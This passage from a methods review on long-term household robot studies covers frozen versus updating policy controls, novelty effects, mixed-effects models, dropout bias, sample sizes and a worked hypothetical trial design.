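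A manufacturer with robots in many homes can separate the effect of updating a policy from other changes over the same period by randomly assigning each home a frozen or an updating policy and comparing how success rates change. Suppose that between autumn and winter, success falls from 90% to 82% in homes with a frozen policy and from 90% to 87% in homes with an updating one. Without the frozen group, the updating policy would appear to have got worse by three percentage points, when updating had actually prevented a further loss of five.

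Comparing an updating policy with a frozen control over weeks of contact with people would reveal the most about drift, but none of the 2025 and 2026 studies discussed here did this. Some recent systems are built for long-term use with updating policies. For example, the Astribot Team's *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) describes household robots whose policies improve with data from their own attempts and people's corrections. The team illustrates the system with representative tasks, such as packing a backpack.

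A two-week study is also too short to get past the novelty effect. The teachers told Baxter and colleagues that the robots distracted both classes in the first week but not in the second. Between the second and third sessions, the share of children who next wanted to play with the robot fell by three percentage points in the class with the adaptive robot and by 14 in the other class. Neither change was statistically significant, and the study ended too soon to show where interest would level off in either class.

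### Comparing each child with their own past

In *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children*, seventeen autistic children aged three to seven had a tabletop robot at home for 41 days on average. The study had no control group. Because autistic children differ so much, the researchers compared each child's results with that child's earlier ones.

The robot played ten maths games and learned which of five difficulty levels suited the child in each. Its reward was the level number if the child made no more than five mistakes, and minus that number otherwise. Level four therefore gave a reward of 4 or −4, and the reward was highest at the hardest level the child could manage. A separate part of the policy learned how much help to give.

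The help settled after 25 to 50 mistakes and requests for help. Game difficulty began to settle only after more than 100 games, or about ten sessions. The children averaged 14 sessions, which left about four to see whether the policy would stay settled. A study of an updating policy should last several times as long as the policy takes to settle, and the maker can estimate that settling time in a pilot.

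Engagement showed no trend in the seven children with usable recordings, but the data were too noisy to reveal a small one. Each child's engagement varied between sessions with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If a child had 14 independent sessions, the estimated change from the first to the last would have a standard error of about ten points, so a steady fall of 15 points could easily go unnoticed. The average change across seven such children would have a standard error of just under four points, so the result is compatible with an average rise or fall of about seven points over the month.

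Maths scores also improved, by about seven points on each of two standardised tests. All the children were in full-time education or therapy at the time, so the robot may not have caused the improvement. In an analysis of engagement by child and difficulty level, differences between children accounted for 91% of the variance, which supports the decision to look at each child separately. But the individual results need some caution because the paper gives both 592 and 129 as the number of games one child played.

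Staggering the start of an intervention across homes makes comparisons within each home more convincing. For example, a maker might release an update to one home in week five, a second in week seven and a third in week nine. If takeovers rise in each home within days of its own update and stay level in the homes still waiting, a holiday or a cold spell is unlikely to have caused the rise.

### Bringing people back for several visits

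Repeated visits to one site cost less than putting a robot in every home. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* describes a planned study of this kind and reports no results yet. People who care for older adults will teach two robot arms in a furnished research house at the Georgia Institute of Technology. One group will make three visits, the first of which includes video training on how to break a task into skills. The other group will make only the last two visits.

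If the trained group does better, the reason could be the training or the extra visit. The researchers plan to control for the number of visits statistically, but this relies on assumptions about how much one visit helps. Giving the other group a first visit without the training would separate the two effects more reliably. The tasks also change from visit to visit, and participants invent their own for the last one, so a change in performance could come from the tasks. The first two visits share an introductory exercise, stacking plastic containers, which allows at least one like-for-like comparison.

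After each visit, the researchers plan to calculate the difference between how well a person thinks the robot performs and how well it really does. Long studies should copy this measure. If the home robot's owner expects 90% success and gets 70%, the difference is 20 points. A growing difference over several weeks would show that the owner has missed either a decline or an improvement.

Rakhymbayeva, Amirova and Sandygulova (2021), in *A Long-Term Engagement with a Social Robot for Autism Therapy*, cite a review in which only five of 96 studies from 2013 to 2015 had more than one session. They also cite a recommendation that long-term studies last at least two months so that people can get used to the robot, but they doubt that any fixed length suits every study. In their own study of 11 children, sessions with familiar activities were more engaging than sessions with unfamiliar ones. A changing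 mix of activities can therefore produce a trend in engagement even if the children's attitude to the robot stays the same.

Studies that follow people for longer usually include fewer of them. *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* reports on a therapy robot that 103 people used once in a laboratory and four people used at home for six weeks. The average usability score was 79 out of 100 in the laboratory and 88 at home. With only four people at home, the higher score could easily be due to chance.

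### A trend for each person

Repeated episodes from several people call for a mixed-effects model, which estimates an average trend and lets each person depart from it. For the home robot, the maker could use

ln[pᵢₜ / (1 − pᵢₜ)] = (β₀ + uᵢ) + (β₁ + vᵢ)t + γDᵢₜ,

where pᵢₜ is the chance of success for owner i in week t, and D is 1 after dark and 0 in daylight. The average owner starts at β₀ and changes by β₁ a week. Owner i starts higher or lower by uᵢ and changes faster or slower by vᵢ. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which is 2.20 at a success rate of 90% and 1.39 at 80%. A slope of −0.1 a week therefore takes an owner from 90% to 80% in about eight weeks.

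Suppose five owners' success rates rise from 80% to 90% while five others' fall from 90% to 80%. The average is 85% at the start and the end, so a model without vᵢ would find no trend, which would suggest that the robot is stable. With vᵢ, the model also estimates how widely the trends vary, so the maker can see that half the homes are getting worse. Leaving out vᵢ also makes the average trend look more certain than it is, because the model then treats hundreds of episodes from one owner as independent evidence about owners in general.

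To compare an updating policy with a frozen one, the maker adds the term δGᵢt, where Gᵢ is 1 for homes with the updating policy and 0 for homes with the frozen one. δ is the difference between the two groups' trends. A straight line fits slow wear better than it fits the sudden change from a knocked camera or a novelty effect that levels off. For those, the maker can add a step at a known date or compare separate periods.

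The model also pulls each home's estimate towards the average, most strongly for homes with few episodes. This makes the estimates more accurate overall, but it can make a badly affected home look nearly normal. The maker should therefore also check every home's raw weekly figures.

### When people leave

People who are unhappy with a robot tend to stop using it, which can make the remaining data look better. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time in five homes and 60% of the time in five others, for an average of 75%. If the owners in the second group stop using it, the average rises to 90%, although the robot's performance has not changed in any home.

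Comparing the same people at both dates removes this false improvement, but it excludes everyone who left. A mixed-effects model includes their data from before they left, and its estimates are sound if those data explain why they left. The estimates can still be misleading if, for example, an owner quits after a bad weekend that the robot failed to log.

The maker can calculate how much the missing results could matter. If the five who left would now have a success rate of 0%, the average over all ten is 45%. If they would have 100%, it is 95%. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting only the 90% average for the five who stayed. The maker could narrow the range by phoning everyone who stops using the robot and, if the owner agrees, leaving the robot in place for a few more weeks of probe tasks.

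### How many people, and how many episodes

For two groups of independent episodes with success rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Telling 90% from 80% requires n = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196.

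Episodes with the same person tend to resemble each other. If each person contributes m episodes and any two of that person's episodes have a correlation of ρ, the maker has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 episodes per person and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 2.9, so each group needs about 568 episodes. The table shows other cases with the same correlation.

| Episodes per person | Episodes needed per group | People needed per group |
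|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 196 |
| 5 | 274 | 55 |
| 20 | 568 | 29 |
| 35 (one week) | 862 | 25 |
| 280 (eight weeks) | 5,664 | 21 |

Extending the study from one week to eight reduces the number of people needed per group by only four. That number cannot fall below about 20, no matter how many episodes each person contributes, because the study has to average out the differences between people. The home study had only four people, far below this number, although it was not designed to compare two policies.

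Comparing each home with its own past takes fewer people, because steady differences between homes cancel out. A study could detect a fall from 90% to 80% in a single home with 196 independent episodes before the change and 196 after it, or about five and a half weeks in each period. But the result would apply only to that home.

Longer studies estimate the rate of change more precisely. If an owner uses the robot equally often throughout and the episodes are independent, doubling the length of the study divides the standard error of the weekly trend by about 2.8, while doubling the number of homes divides it by only 1.4. Longer studies are therefore good at detecting slow drift within a home, but adding homes is better for finding out whether that drift is common.

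### Simulated users and recordings

In simulation, Patel and Chernova could run the same households twice, with and without the robot's actions in the training data, which is impossible in real homes. A robot maker can also use simulation to check its study plan, by generating 1,000 artificial trials in which success falls from 90% to 80% and counting how often the planned analysis detects the fall.

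The behavior that designers build into simulated users limits what a simulation can show about real people. The Lincoln researchers simulated five more weeks of tours to see how much their policy would still explore. Their simulated visitors never walked away, so the result was an upper limit on exploration, as the researchers acknowledge. The simulation also could not show whether visitors would finish the tour, which was the main result of the real study.

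Recordings contain real behaviour and let researchers compare several monitors on identical episodes, as Jadhav and colleagues did with recordings of robot arms. However, the people and scenes in a recording can't respond to a new policy. Simulations and recordings are useful for choosing detectors and thresholds before a trial, but they can't replace observing people over the weeks they take to get used to a robot.

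### A trial of the home robot

Suppose the maker of the hypothetical home robot wants to know whether the robot drifts and whether monthly updates help. The company recruits 60 homes and delivers six robots a week for ten weeks. Because the deliveries are staggered, some homes reach week eight in autumn and others in winter, which helps separate the effect of time in use from that of the season.

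All the robots start with the same frozen policy. After eight weeks, the maker pairs homes with similar success rates and tosses a coin to decide which home in each pair gets updates.

| Weeks in use | 30 homes with the frozen policy | 30 homes with updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Original policy, settling in | Original policy, settling in |
| 5–8 | Original policy, reference period | Original policy, reference period |
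| 9–16 | Original policy | New version in weeks 9 and 13 |
| 17–20 | Original policy | Original policy in 15 homes, latest version in 15 |

In this trial the reference period is weeks five to eight instead of the first four weeks, because much of the novelty effect should be over by then. The owners know that the robot's behaviour may change, but not when it may change or which group they are in. Owners can ask for the previous version back at any time. The maker still counts their homes in the original group, because otherwise the updating group would gradually lose the homes where updates went badly.

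The main outcome is the share of episodes in weeks 13 to 16 that succeed without a takeover. Each home contributes about 140 episodes over those weeks. If the correlation between episodes from the same home is 0.1, the maker needs 21 homes per group to distinguish a 90% success rate from 80%, so it can lose nine homes from each group. It records this outcome and the mixed-effects model before the first delivery.

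The robot logs the room, the light, the policy version and the times of each request and handover. Every week it lifts the marked glass at its dock 20 times. With the owners' permission, someone checks five random 30-second clips per home each week for success and takeovers. When all the homes are active, that is 300 clips, or two and a half hours of video, a week. In weeks 4, 8, 16 and 20, the owners estimate how often the robot succeeds and say whether there are any tasks they no longer ask it to do.

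The CUSUM tests run in every home throughout the trial. If an alarm leads to a repair, the engineer records the date and the part, so that an improvement from new gripper pads is not mistaken for the benefit of an update.

In week 17, the maker restores the original policy in 15 of the 30 updated homes, chosen at random. It excludes the first week, while the owners readjust, and compares each home's next three weeks with its own weeks 13 to 16. If success falls in the restored homes but not in the others, the updates were probably helping. If success stays the same in both groups, either the updates made little difference or the owners have learned to get good results from both versions. The takeover counts and the time owners wait for the glass may show which explanation is right. If the frozen group has declined since its reference period, the maker can look for the cause with the probe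 tasks and the other tests described earlier.
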